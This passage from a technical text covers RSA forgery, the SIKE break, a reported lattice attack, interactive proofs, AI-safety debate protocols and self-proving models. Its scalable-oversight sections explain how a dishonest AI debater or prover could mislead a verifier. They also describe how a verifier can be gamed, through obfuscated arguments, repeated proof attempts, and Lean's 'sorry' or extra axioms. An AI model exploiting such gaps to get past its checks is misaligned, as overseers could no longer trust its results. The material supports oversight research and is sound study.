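Earlier alarms about RSA also proved unfounded. SoylentNews recounts that a 2023 paper on breaking RSA with quantum computers relied on a method that critics had already debunked. In 2024, news reports treated the factoring of a 50-bit number as a threat to RSA, although a laptop can factor a number of that size almost instantly by trial division. Anyone who could factor 2,048-bit numbers could prove it by publishing the factors of the challenge number RSA-2048, which others could check with one multiplication.

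### Forging signatures without factoring

In the example with N = 55, the signature on 2 is 18 and the signature on 3 is 42. Their product, 756, leaves remainder 41 when divided by 55. This is a valid signature on 6, since 41^3 leaves remainder 6. A forger who persuades the owner to sign 2 and 3 can therefore sign 6 without knowing the primes. Most real systems prevent this by first putting the message into a fixed format, called padding. The product of padded messages almost never has this format.

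Researchers at UC San Diego and Inria, the French computer science institute, have turned this weakness into a much stronger attack. They collect many signatures on unpadded numbers from a device or service that holds the key, then use a variant of the number field sieve to sign any other message offline. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* gives the estimated number of operations.

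| Key length in bits | Factoring the key | Forging after collecting signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^80 | 2^65 |
| 2,048 | 2^112 | 2^90 |
| 3,072 | 2^128 | 2^105 |
| 4,096 | 2^144 | 2^119 |

Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) reports that researchers carried out an attack on a 1,024-bit RSA key without factoring it. The attack took about 1,380 core-years, while factoring the key would take at least 500,000. The work had not been peer reviewed when the reports appeared. The attack is also limited because it requires unpadded signatures. Privacy Pass, a protocol that lets people prove they have passed a check without identifying themselves, issues such signatures, but an attacker would need about 2^43 of them. Nadia Heninger, one of the researchers, compared that number to the traffic Cloudflare handles in a day.

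Padding may protect less than people had assumed. According to *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026), Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with researchers from the same two institutions, found in November that padding stops helping if the attacker controls about half or more of the padded block. Their method improves on the best known attack of this kind on 1,024-bit keys by a factor of 1,600, but it does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more. Both results make forgery easier under certain conditions without improving the best method of factoring a single key, so they contradict the common belief that breaking RSA means factoring the key.

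### The collapse of SIKE in 2022

SIKE was a system for agreeing on a secret key, designed to resist quantum computers. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. Cryptographers had studied the underlying scheme since 2011. In July 2022 NIST, the US standards institute, advanced SIKE to another round of its competition for new encryption standards.

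Before the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a key of the smallest proposed size in about an hour on a single processor core. The designers had meant breaking such a key to be about as hard as searching through all 128-bit keys. Follow-up work showed that such attacks run in polynomial time, so longer keys could not make the system secure.

Besides the two curves, SIKE's public keys reveal where the secret map sends certain points, so that both parties can arrive at the same secret. Castryck and Decru combined this extra information with a 1997 theorem to recover the map. Finding an isogeny without the extra points still appears to be hard, and other proposed systems rely on that problem.

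SIKE's years of survival showed only that the people who had tried to break it had not found an attack. The theorem eventually used to break it was older than the system. SIKE also depended on the hardness of a narrower problem than the well-known one behind it, just as forging an RSA signature is a different problem from factoring. It therefore matters how long people have studied the exact problem a system depends on, including any extra information an attacker receives.

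### Quantum computers and lattices

In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large and reliable quantum computer could factor integers in polynomial time. Nobody has built one large enough to threaten RSA, but in 2024 NIST published replacements based on module lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures.

The quantum attack that Anthropic claimed on 30 November 2026 exploits the repeating structure of these lattices. For k components of size n, CIRG gives its running time, leaving out less important factors, as

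n^(poly(k) · log n),

where poly(k) is some polynomial in k. If the exponent were just log2 n, an attack with n = 256 would take 256^8 = 2^64 operations. Doubling n to 512 would raise this only to 512^9 = 2^81, while an attack that takes exponential time would have to square its number of operations. This is why CIRG expects security against quantum computers to grow much more slowly than people had believed if designers increase n.

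ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add components to reach higher security levels. At this size, the dominant terms are the ones the simplified calculation leaves out. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of either standard would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even under assumptions that favour the attacker. (News reports have also given this figure as a number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, but it counts operations.) Previously known attacks need vastly less computation and are already impractical. CIRG used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate its cost, and it expects improvements soon. It is unknown whether they will lower the cost at n = 256.

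Three independent researchers who had reviewed Anthropic's paper on attacking quantum-resistant encryption considered the attack possible in theory but completely impractical, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026). One of them said that it came as a surprise. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Anthropic has less long-term confidence in structured lattices as a result. In July the company had disclosed an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. It found that attack with its Claude Mythos Preview model. CIRG mentions a separate line of attack on structured lattices that runs on ordinary computers and uses OpenAI's claimed refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. These attacks take slightly less than exponential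 time.

### What the official bodies advised

CIRG, a group of independent cryptographers, recommends continuing the move to the new standards. Delay would prolong the use of schemes such as RSA, which a quantum computer could break with far fewer resources than the new lattice attack needs. The group advises users to choose the highest security level each application can support and to design systems so that a scheme can be replaced quickly. It also wants NIST to standardise more schemes with different mathematical foundations, even if they are less efficient.

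Governments responded to the rumours about RSA. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency said on 30 November that it was reviewing the claims. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026), the US National Security Agency issued an advisory on 2 December calling for an immediate move to post-quantum encryption, and the British government promised guidance on the same move. Neither step implies that anyone has broken RSA-2048.

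### Which checks depend on hardness

A fast factoring algorithm would make factors easier to find, but multiplying two proposed factors would still show whether they were correct. Similarly, faster search would not let a wrong answer pass when an assignment is checked against a formula's clauses or a proof is checked line by line.

A signature check is different because valid signatures exist even for messages the owner would never agree to sign. In the example with N = 55, every message from 0 to 54 has one. Checking that 18^3 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 55 proves that 18 is a valid signature on 2, but this is evidence that the owner made the signature only if nobody else could have found it.

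| Check | What we want to know | If finding becomes easy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two proposed factors | whether their product is N | the check is as good as before |
| Look up the clauses of a 3-SAT formula | whether an assignment satisfies it | the check is as good as before |
| Verify a signature | whether the key's owner signed the message | forgeries pass |
| Compare a file's hash with a published one | whether it is the original file | a substitute can pass |

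A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file or text. Many inputs share each hash, so the comparison in the last row relies on the difficulty of finding a second input that matches. Hashes can also hide a text until its author reveals it, but only if the text is hard to guess. Before Anthropic's lattice paper appeared, the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted a hash of its title to show that he had seen it. Less than an hour later, according to Freedom Bunker, Michael Debono posted a title with the same hash. Anyone with a list of plausible titles can test each one in an instant, so finding a match this way doesn't require any weakness in the hash function.

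A web browser uses signatures to check that it has reached the right site. Anyone who recovered a site's RSA key could impersonate the site, although with current connection methods the key alone would not decrypt earlier sessions. A device that trusts a broken signature scheme could also install a forged software update. Old signatures lose their value too, because a forger can backdate a new document. A hybrid system reduces these risks by requiring two signatures that depend on different hard problems, so a forger has to break both.

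A check depends on hardness if someone with unlimited computing time could get a wrong answer past it. No amount of computing will produce two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 7, but a forger with enough time can find a valid signature by trying every candidate. Some methods for checking long computations are also reliable only if whoever supplies the answer has limited computing power.

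## Checking long computations by questioning the prover

The proof that five colours are not enough to colour the numbers from 1 to 161 in Schur's problem takes up more than 2,000 terabytes, and nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate. A checker can work with far less evidence if it is allowed to ask questions. In complexity theory, the prover makes a claim and the verifier checks it. The verifier has little computing power and does not trust the prover.

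### Questions the prover cannot predict

Asking questions does not help a verifier that follows a fixed program, because the prover can work out every question in advance, and a transcript of the conversation would serve as an ordinary certificate. The verifier therefore has to choose at least some of its questions at random and accept a small risk of error.

An interactive proof for a decision problem is a polynomial-time verifier that tosses coins, exchanges messages with a prover and meets two conditions:

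- Completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, no prover makes the verifier accept with probability above 1/3, however much computing power it has.

Repeating the conversation and taking the majority verdict makes both errors as small as we like.

IP is the class of decision problems with interactive proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. PSPACE contains NP, coNP and the rest of the polynomial hierarchy, along with problems such as deciding which player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, using the sum-check protocol that Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan had found shortly before.

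### Counting solutions with sum-check

With sum-check, a prover can convince a verifier of the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. The formula (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) has four: 011, 100, 101 and 111. We first turn it into a polynomial, using the technique from the discussion of algebrization, which replaces "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x:

g(x1, x2, x3) = (1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2)) (1 − x2(1 − x3)).

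This polynomial equals 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at the others, so its values at the eight assignments add up to 4. The protocol also depends on the values of g at numbers such as 3 and 5, which are not truth values. We calculate modulo 13, keeping only the remainder on division by 13. The count is at most 8, so two different counts always leave different remainders.

In each round the prover leaves one variable open as X, sums g over both values of every later variable, and sends the resulting polynomial. The verifier checks that the polynomial's values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim. The verifier then picks a random challenge from 0 to 12 and substitutes it for X, which gives the claim for the next round.

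| Round | Claim | Prover's polynomial | Values at 0 and 1 | Challenge | Next claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2X + 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | (3 − 2X)(2 − X) | 6 + 1 = 7 | 5 | 21, which leaves 8 |
| 3 | 8 | −7(5X − 4) | 28 − 7 = 21, which leaves 8 | 2 | −42, which leaves 10 |

To get the first polynomial, the prover adds up four values of g. When x2 is 0, g equals X for both values of x3, so these two values sum to 2X. When x2 is 1, g equals x3, so the other two sum to 0 + 1 = 1.

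After the third round no variables remain, so the verifier computes g(3, 5, 2) itself. The first factor is 1 − (−2)(−4) = −7 and the second is 1 − 5(−1) = 6. Their product is −42, which is 10 modulo 13, so the verifier accepts after evaluating g at one point instead of eight.

### Why a false count usually fails

Suppose the prover claims there are five solutions. It can't send the correct polynomial, 2X + 1, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. It could send 3X + 1, whose values add up to 5, but the two lines meet only at X = 0, so any challenge other than 0 leaves the prover with another false claim. If the challenge is 3, for example, the prover must claim 10 when the true value is 7. If the prover's claim is still false after the last round, the verifier detects this with its own calculation.

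Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, even modulo a prime. The degree of g is 1 in x1, 2 in x2 and 1 in x3, and the verifier rejects any message of higher degree. A false claim can therefore turn into a true one with probability at most 1/13 in the first round, 2/13 in the second and 1/13 in the third. Adding these gives the prover at most a 4/13 chance of deceiving the verifier, or about 31 per cent, and the best cheating strategy reaches about 28 per cent. Replacing 13 with the prime 2^61 − 1 lowers the bound to about 1.7 × 10^−18 with the same number of rounds.

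The formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses takes 100 rounds, and the prover sends one polynomial in each. The degrees of these polynomials add up to at most 1,290, one for each literal in each clause. Each polynomial has one more coefficient than its degree, so the messages contain at most 1,390 numbers. If the arithmetic is done modulo the prime 2^127 − 1, the verifier accepts a false count with probability below 10^−35. The prover can also use this protocol to show that a formula is unsatisfiable, by proving that its count of satisfying assignments is zero.

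The conversation is convincing only to someone who knows that the challenges were random, because a prover who knew them in advance could produce a transcript that passes every check for a false count. The honest prover also has a lot to compute. For 100 variables, the obvious way to compute the first message is to add up 2^99 terms, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method.

For PSPACE, the protocol must handle formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for every". Shamir's proof turns "for every" into a product over 0 and 1, and "there is" into a similar expression. Each of these can double the degree of the polynomial, so the protocol uses extra rounds to reduce it. The honest prover must be able to solve PSPACE problems, which may take exponential time.

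### Making the prover commit to its answers

A verifier can check even more by questioning two provers who cannot communicate, much as police interview suspects in separate rooms. In 1990 László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that the problems with such proofs are exactly those in NEXP, whose yes answers have certificates that a program can check in exponential time. The honest provers may need exponential time or more, and the verifier must be sure that they can't exchange messages.

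The second prover helps by making it harder for the first to adapt its answers to the questions. Adapting would let a prover cheat on the unsatisfiable formula G, where every assignment violates exactly one of the eight clauses. If the prover writes down three bits before the verifier picks a random clause, the bits violate that clause with probability 1/8, but a prover who hears the clause first can always choose bits that satisfy it.

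In a probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), the prover must write down the whole proof before the verifier chooses which places to read. The PCP theorem, discussed earlier as a limit on approximation, turns any instance of an NP problem into a formula that is either satisfiable or far from satisfiable. The proof is an assignment to that formula. In Johan Håstad's version, a false claim passes a check of one random clause with probability only slightly above 7/8. If that probability is 0.88, the claim passes 100 checks with probability below three in a million, and the verifier reads at most 300 bits, however long the proof is. An honest prover needs an ordinary certificate for the original instance, which it can convert into the proof in polynomial time.

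### Delegating a computation

People who send a computation to someone else's computer need a prover that can finish in a reasonable time. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum introduced doubly efficient interactive proofs. In these proofs, the prover runs in time polynomial in the time the computation takes, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

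Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit arranged in layers. The prover claims an output, and sum-check turns this into a claim about the layer below. Repeating this for every layer leads to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly. For example, a circuit with 50 layers of 20 million gates each has a billion gates. Each layer takes about 50 rounds, because a gate's two inputs are identified by 25-bit labels, so the whole proof takes about 2,500 rounds of short messages. The protocol saves the most work on computations with few layers. The circuit's wiring must follow a rule simple enough for the verifier to use without reading the whole circuit.

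Succinct arguments need less communication but are sound only against provers with limited computing power. In 1992 Joe Kilian showed how to build one from a PCP. The prover hashes the pieces of its long proof in pairs, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, which it sends to the verifier. When the verifier asks for a piece, the prover also sends the other hashes needed to recompute that final hash. If the proof has 2^30 pieces, each requested piece needs 30 hashes. At 32 bytes a hash, 300 pieces need 288 kilobytes of hashes. The honest prover has to carry out the computation and encode its record as a PCP.

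To change a piece after hearing the question, the prover would have to find a different input with the same hash, which should take far too long. Silvio Micali later removed the need for interaction by having the prover derive the verifier's questions from a hash of its own proof, so anyone can check the result afterwards. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that such arguments are already widely used in practice. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, are wary of relying on the unproved cryptographic assumptions behind these arguments, partly because of the claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

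### When the check involves human judgement

All these methods need an exact description of the computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) considers a long contract written by a language model, where only a person can judge whether each passage is acceptable. The paper represents the person as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how it reaches the answers.

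At the end of sum-check, the verifier could compute g(3, 5, 2) because it had a formula for g. A person can judge passages that exist but has no opinion about a point that corresponds to no passage. With some oracles, IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false. Theorists interested in supervising AI systems have therefore looked for proofs that relativize, meaning they work with every oracle.

### Debate as a replacement for polynomials

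*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose Alice claims that the formula (x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) has five solutions, and Bob disagrees. At each step, Alice must split her count in two, and Bob picks the half he thinks is wrong.

| Assignments in dispute | Alice's count | How she splits it | Bob disputes |
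|---|---|---|---|
| all eight | 5 | 1 with x1 false, 4 with x1 true | x1 true |
| x1 true | 4 | 2 with x2 false, 2 with x2 true | x2 true |
| x1 and x2 true | 2 | 1 with x3 false, 1 with x3 true | x3 false |

Alice now claims that 110 satisfies the formula, but the judge checks the second clause and sees that it doesn't. For 100 variables, the debate takes 100 steps and ends with one actual assignment. It needs no random numbers and works with any oracle, because the judge never evaluates anything between two assignments. Irving et al. use the same method to count the primes up to 2^n. Their judge adds and subtracts, then tests one number at the end.

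"AI Safety via Debate" proves that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play between two debaters, Alice and Bob, gives the correct answer after polynomially many moves. If only Alice moves, she supplies a certificate, and debate covers NP. If Bob may reply once, debate covers questions of the form "Is there an x such that, for every y, the judge accepts?" Each further move adds another alternation between "there is" and "for every", and polynomially many alternations reach PSPACE.

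The theorem assumes that both debaters always find the best move, however much computing power that takes. In the example, Bob has to know which half contains the error, so he must be able to count solutions himself. The original paper describes these results as analogies and treats it as an empirical question whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

### Complexity classes for other proposals

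*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (Hubinger, 2020) applied the same measure to other ways of training AI systems under human supervision. The paper models the human as a polynomial-time program. A proposal reaches a complexity class if the human has a strategy under which an optimal model answers every question in the class correctly.

| Class | Proposals shown to reach it |
|---|---|
| P | imitating a person's answers |
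| PSPACE | debate |
| EXP (exponential time) | market making, in which one model predicts a person's conclusion and another tries to change the prediction; imitative amplification, in which a model imitates a person who can consult it; amplification trained on a person's approval; recursive reward modelling, in which models help people evaluate other models |
| NEXP | debate with cross-examination, in which the judge can question separate copies of each debater |
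| R (every problem that some program solves) | imitative amplification and market making with pointers to texts too long to read |

These are lower bounds. Hubinger first placed recursive reward modelling and both kinds of amplification without pointers in PSPACE, and a follow-up post raised all three to EXP. In the proof for imitative amplification, the person does one step of a computation and asks the model for the result of the remaining steps. If the model answers exactly as that person would, its answers are correct for the last step, then for the one before it, and so on back to the start.

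A class can be within reach in this sense even if the person can't check the answers. The definition assumes an optimal model, which is why even R is within reach, but the person can't confirm that a particular model is optimal. One commenter objected that physical machines presumably can't solve problems outside P, so no real system would be optimal. Another replied that results about the optimum are still useful, just as people trust a learning method more if it would find the best policy with unlimited data and computing power. Such results are reasonable evidence for choosing a training method, but they are weaker than the soundness of sum-check, which holds against every prover.

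### An honest debater with limited time

The 2024 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues removes the need for an all-powerful honest debater. Suppose a computation takes T steps, some of which consult human judgement. Alice writes out all the steps, Bob points to one he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The honest debater needs time of order T log T, and the number of human judgements does not grow with T. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

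The theorem requires a complete written record that people could check in full if they had enough time. The debaters must also be able to predict human judgements accurately. For problems in NP, the honest debater receives the certificate as part of its input, so the theorem does not cover how hard the certificate is to find.

People often disagree, so the paper also treats a judgement as a random answer with some probability of yes. This version also requires that if every such probability changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result changes by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The average of 1,000 answers meets this condition with a small K. A test of whether the number of yes answers is odd fails it, because one changed answer can reverse the result. The judge needs a number of samples proportional to K^2, which is about 20 million for K = 1 with the constants printed in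 the paper. The number is fixed, as the theorem guarantees, but nobody could collect that many human judgements for one debate. The Lean version of the proof uses different constants, and a better analysis might lower them considerably.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) returns to debaters with unlimited power and counts the bits that the judge has to read. If a circuit with m gates can answer the question, Alice writes down the value of every gate and Bob names a faulty one. The judge reads log2 m bits for the gate's number and three more for its value and its two inputs, so a circuit with a million gates needs about 23 bits. The paper proves that debates in which the judge reads a number of bits proportional to log n, for inputs of length n, can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information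 for each input length.

The paper's example of about 20 bits for an input of a million bits is close to the minimum for any question that depends on the whole input. Some questions may need more, since the upper bound for a circuit with 10^18 gates is 63 bits. Proving that they do would be difficult, because a proof that some problem in NP requires at least log2 n + 6 bits would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best lower bound cited in the paper is about 5n.

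### A flaw that neither side can find

Writing out every step of a very long argument is impractical, so the original proposal let Alice divide a claim into parts and Bob choose one to pursue. But she can divide it so that Bob can't find the false part. Suppose she claims that RSA-2048, a product of two large primes, is itself prime. She splits the possible factors into intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run a fast test and learn that the number is composite. But the rules let Alice choose the argument, so he can win only by naming an interval that contains a factor, which nobody knows how to do.

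This is called the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, answer it by changing what Bob has to do:

1. Alice answers the question and divides her argument into q subclaims.
2. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
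4. They repeat this for the chosen subclaim, and a human judgement settles the last round.

Alice gains points if the next estimates, or the final judgement, move in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they move the other way. In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the q intervals a probability of 1/q of containing the smaller factor. If Alice can't find the factor either, she will probably choose an interval that doesn't contain it, where his estimate is wrong by only 1/q. She therefore gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

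The main theorem requires a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. Suppose a conclusion depends on whether most studies support a drug, and two thirds do. Reversing the conclusion requires overturning at least a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. If the conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ is q, because one error can reverse it.

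Let d be the number of levels in the argument. The theorem has two parts:

- Completeness: if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, she can expect to score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob. If these conditions fail for a small share of questions, so may the guarantee.
- Soundness: for every strategy of Alice's, Bob has a strategy that limits her average score to p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions she answers correctly.

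Bob's strategy is a circuit whose size is proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d^2/η^2 and which may call Alice's program at every gate. To make lying unprofitable, η must be less than 1/ρ^(d+1). For ρ = 4 and d = 10, the factor 1/η^2 alone exceeds 10^13. Bob's effort is therefore "comparable" to Alice's only in the sense used in complexity theory, which ignores polynomial factors. The proof also constructs his strategy using the correct answers, so it shows that a good strategy exists without giving a practical way to find it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from Britain's AI Security Institute, suggests that the exponential time this construction takes is probably unavoidable in general.

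Stability is needed only for completeness, so an unstable argument can't help a dishonest Alice, but an honest Alice who relies on one will lose the debate. Even if her number is prime, she can't win by claiming that none of many intervals contains a factor, and would need another argument. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, and the paper suggests leaving those to a proof checker such as Lean. UK AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable step. For example, misunderstanding the question at the start could ruin everything that follows.

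The original 2025 preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. A July 2026 version corrects this by instead limiting how much each subclaim's own probability may change.

### The price of sensitive arguments

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found the error, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol for the same problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice again divides her claim into subclaims, but also has to state the answer to each. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or picks a subclaim at random and continues with it.

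Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, when in fact fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 don't support it, so if Bob checks one of them at random, he finds a false claim with probability at least 17/66, or about 26 per cent. If she claimed that only 50 papers support it, a single false claim could change the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it, so the protocol rejects such an argument.

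In general, Bob solves a linear program to decide how often to pick each subclaim. The program's optimum, called the fractional block sensitivity, is at most ρ for every argument the protocol allows. When a claim is false, Bob therefore picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ at each level, so Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d over d levels. For ρ = 4 and five levels, this bound is 1/1,024, so about 4,700 runs catch a false claim with probability 99 per cent. If each claim had 99 subclaims, checking every branch over five levels would take about 9.5 billion judgements.

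An honest Alice always wins if she can solve the subproblems and has an argument with low enough sensitivity. This guarantee holds for every question, while the one for prover-estimator debate holds on average over questions. Bob's strategy also no longer depends on Alice's.

The paper proves that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. If every step of the argument has sensitivity at least ρ and all the final judgements are about different questions, Bob and the judge together need at least (1 − 2e)ρ^d judgements to be right with probability 1 − e. In the example above, they need at least 820 judgements to be right 90 per cent of the time. Doing better would require some knowledge of how the judgements are made, just as sum-check requires a formula for g.

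### One prover that nobody has to trust

Debate works only if one side is willing and able to argue for the truth. Chen and colleagues drop this assumption for robust computations, whose result stays the same if up to a share ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover lists all the answers it claims to have received from the oracle. Once the list is fixed, the computation no longer depends on the oracle, so an ordinary interactive proof can show that the result follows from the list. The verifier then checks a random sample of the listed answers against the real oracle. If the result is wrong, more than a share ε of the listed answers must be wrong. For ε = 1 per cent, 500 checks would miss every wrong answer with probability below 0.7 per cent.

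Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had proved that no interactive proof works for every computation with every oracle. If the result depends on each of a million unpredictable oracle answers, the verifier has to check them all.

The list must stay fixed while the verifier samples from it, or the prover could adapt its answers to the questions, as with the formula G. Since an AI model runs on a computer, Guan and colleagues let the verifier save the prover's state and restore it before each question, so the prover can't remember the other questions. After reading the circuit once, the verifier makes a number of oracle calls proportional to 1/ε and takes time nearly proportional to the length of the input and output, plus 1/ε. The honest prover takes time nearly proportional to the size of the computation. The proof is sound even against a prover with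 unlimited computing power.

In a test on computations with up to 2^26 (about 67 million) oracle calls, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls, with an error probability of 2^−40. Its check was faster than running the computation directly from about seven million calls upwards, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. The guarantee fails if the prover can store information anywhere that the verifier does not also restore.

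## Applying exact checkers to the answers of learned systems

The soundness of an interactive proof holds against every prover, including a trained neural network. If a network supplies an answer and a fixed program checks it, the program therefore rejects wrong answers without looking inside the network. Training affects only completeness, which here means how often the network supplies a correct answer with evidence that passes the check.

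### A network that proves its arithmetic

Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it can usually convince a fixed verifier that its answers are correct. They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. For 212 and 159 it is 53. Along with 53, the network has to output two multipliers, here 1 and −1, and the verifier makes two tests:

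- 53 divides both 212 and 159;
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

Any number that divides both 212 and 159 also divides every sum of their multiples. The second test shows that 53 is such a sum, so every common divisor divides 53 and can't be larger than 53. If a network output 1 instead, it would pass the first test but fail the second with any multipliers, because every sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier therefore never accepts a wrong answer. Suitable multipliers exist for every pair of numbers, by Bézout's identity.

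Amit and colleagues trained a small network, with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. They compared three ways of teaching it to prove its answers:

- In transcript learning, the network learns to imitate proofs that the verifier accepts.
- In annotated transcript learning, these proofs also include the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for finding the divisor and the multipliers.
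- In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the network writes its own proofs, and its parameters change only when the verifier accepts one. The network must already succeed some of the time, or it has nothing to learn from.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | not tested |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
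| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The network trained only on answers has the highest average accuracy, but about two in 1,000 answers are wrong, and nothing in the output shows which two. With annotated transcripts, about 14 answers in 1,000 are wrong, and the verifier rejects all of them. It also rejects about 26 correct answers that lack a valid proof, so a rejected answer is still more likely to be right than wrong. It accepts the other 960 or so, all of which are correct. Accepted answers would still be correct even if someone chose the pairs to confuse the network, but the verifier could then accept almost none.

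Training with verifier feedback needs no ready-made proofs, but it was slow. The only such run took a month and four days, compared with about 75 minutes for a run with annotated transcripts. The networks trained on annotated transcripts also did more than copy Euclid's steps. They proved their answers for more pairs than Euclid's algorithm can finish within the number of steps shown in training.

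This task doesn't require a network, since Euclid's algorithm solves any pair of this size in fewer than 20 divisions. For harder problems, it may be impossible to find proofs to train on. One can sometimes create examples by working backwards, as Pratt did when he built a prime from known factors, but Amit and colleagues warn that a network may then learn patterns specific to the program that built the examples. Their methods also train a separate network for each task.

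### Agents as provers

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, tested how well agents based on large language models can act as the prover. Of the 100 cases in their benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, 36 require the agent to find a short certificate and 40 require it to answer questions over several rounds. The other 24 require a proof accepted by a checker for Lean, DRAT or Dafny, which checks programs against specifications.

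In one of the multi-round tasks, the agent has to prove that two graphs differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, shuffles the names and asks the agent which graph it picked. If the graphs differed only in those names, the agent could only guess, and would guess right 23 times in a row with probability 2^−23, about one in 8.4 million. Every verifier in the benchmark has a soundness error no larger than this.

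OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62 of the 100 cases on average over three runs, and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41. The difference was largest in the multi-round cases, where Sol passed 21 of 40 and Terra about nine. Many failures had little to do with mathematics. Sol found the right method in eight of the multi-round cases it failed, and Terra in seven. The scores are useful for comparing agents, but they don't estimate success on ordinary proof tasks, because Shu and colleagues kept only cases that Sol could solve when given the hidden structure and a reference solution, and that at least one weaker model failed.

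A failed attempt wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone. Repeated attempts are riskier because the error probability of 2^−23 applies to a single conversation. An agent that can try a million times to prove the same false claim, with fresh random questions each time, may succeed with probability up to 11 per cent. The verifier's designer therefore has to allow for the number of attempts. A check that never accepts a wrong answer, like the one for common divisors, doesn't have this problem.

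### What the Lean kernel checks

A Lean proof is an expression in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that it proves the stated theorem. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. When an expression applies this function to an input, the kernel confirms that the input is a proof of A and then treats the result as a proof of B. It works through the whole expression this way and compares the final result with the theorem. The check is the same whether a person or an AI model wrote the expression. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, tells users that they need to trust only the kernel, not him or his automation.

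A Lean file can still compile without proving its theorem, because the word "sorry" can stand in for a missing proof and an author can add a new axiom, even one that asserts the theorem. Lean's package index describes a tool called Comparator that guards against both. The user states the theorem in a trusted file, with "sorry" in place of a proof, and the prover supplies a second file with the same theorem and a proof. Comparator checks that the two statements match and that the proof uses only permitted axioms, usually Lean's three standard ones.

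Companies also use this arrangement for software. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, and AI systems then prove that the code meets a specification. They write that AI output cannot compromise soundness, because Lean's kernel checks every proof. That holds for the proofs, but the kernel does not check whether the specification describes the intended behavior, and a faulty translation could lead to a correct proof about the wrong program.

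### Who has confirmed the Riemann proof

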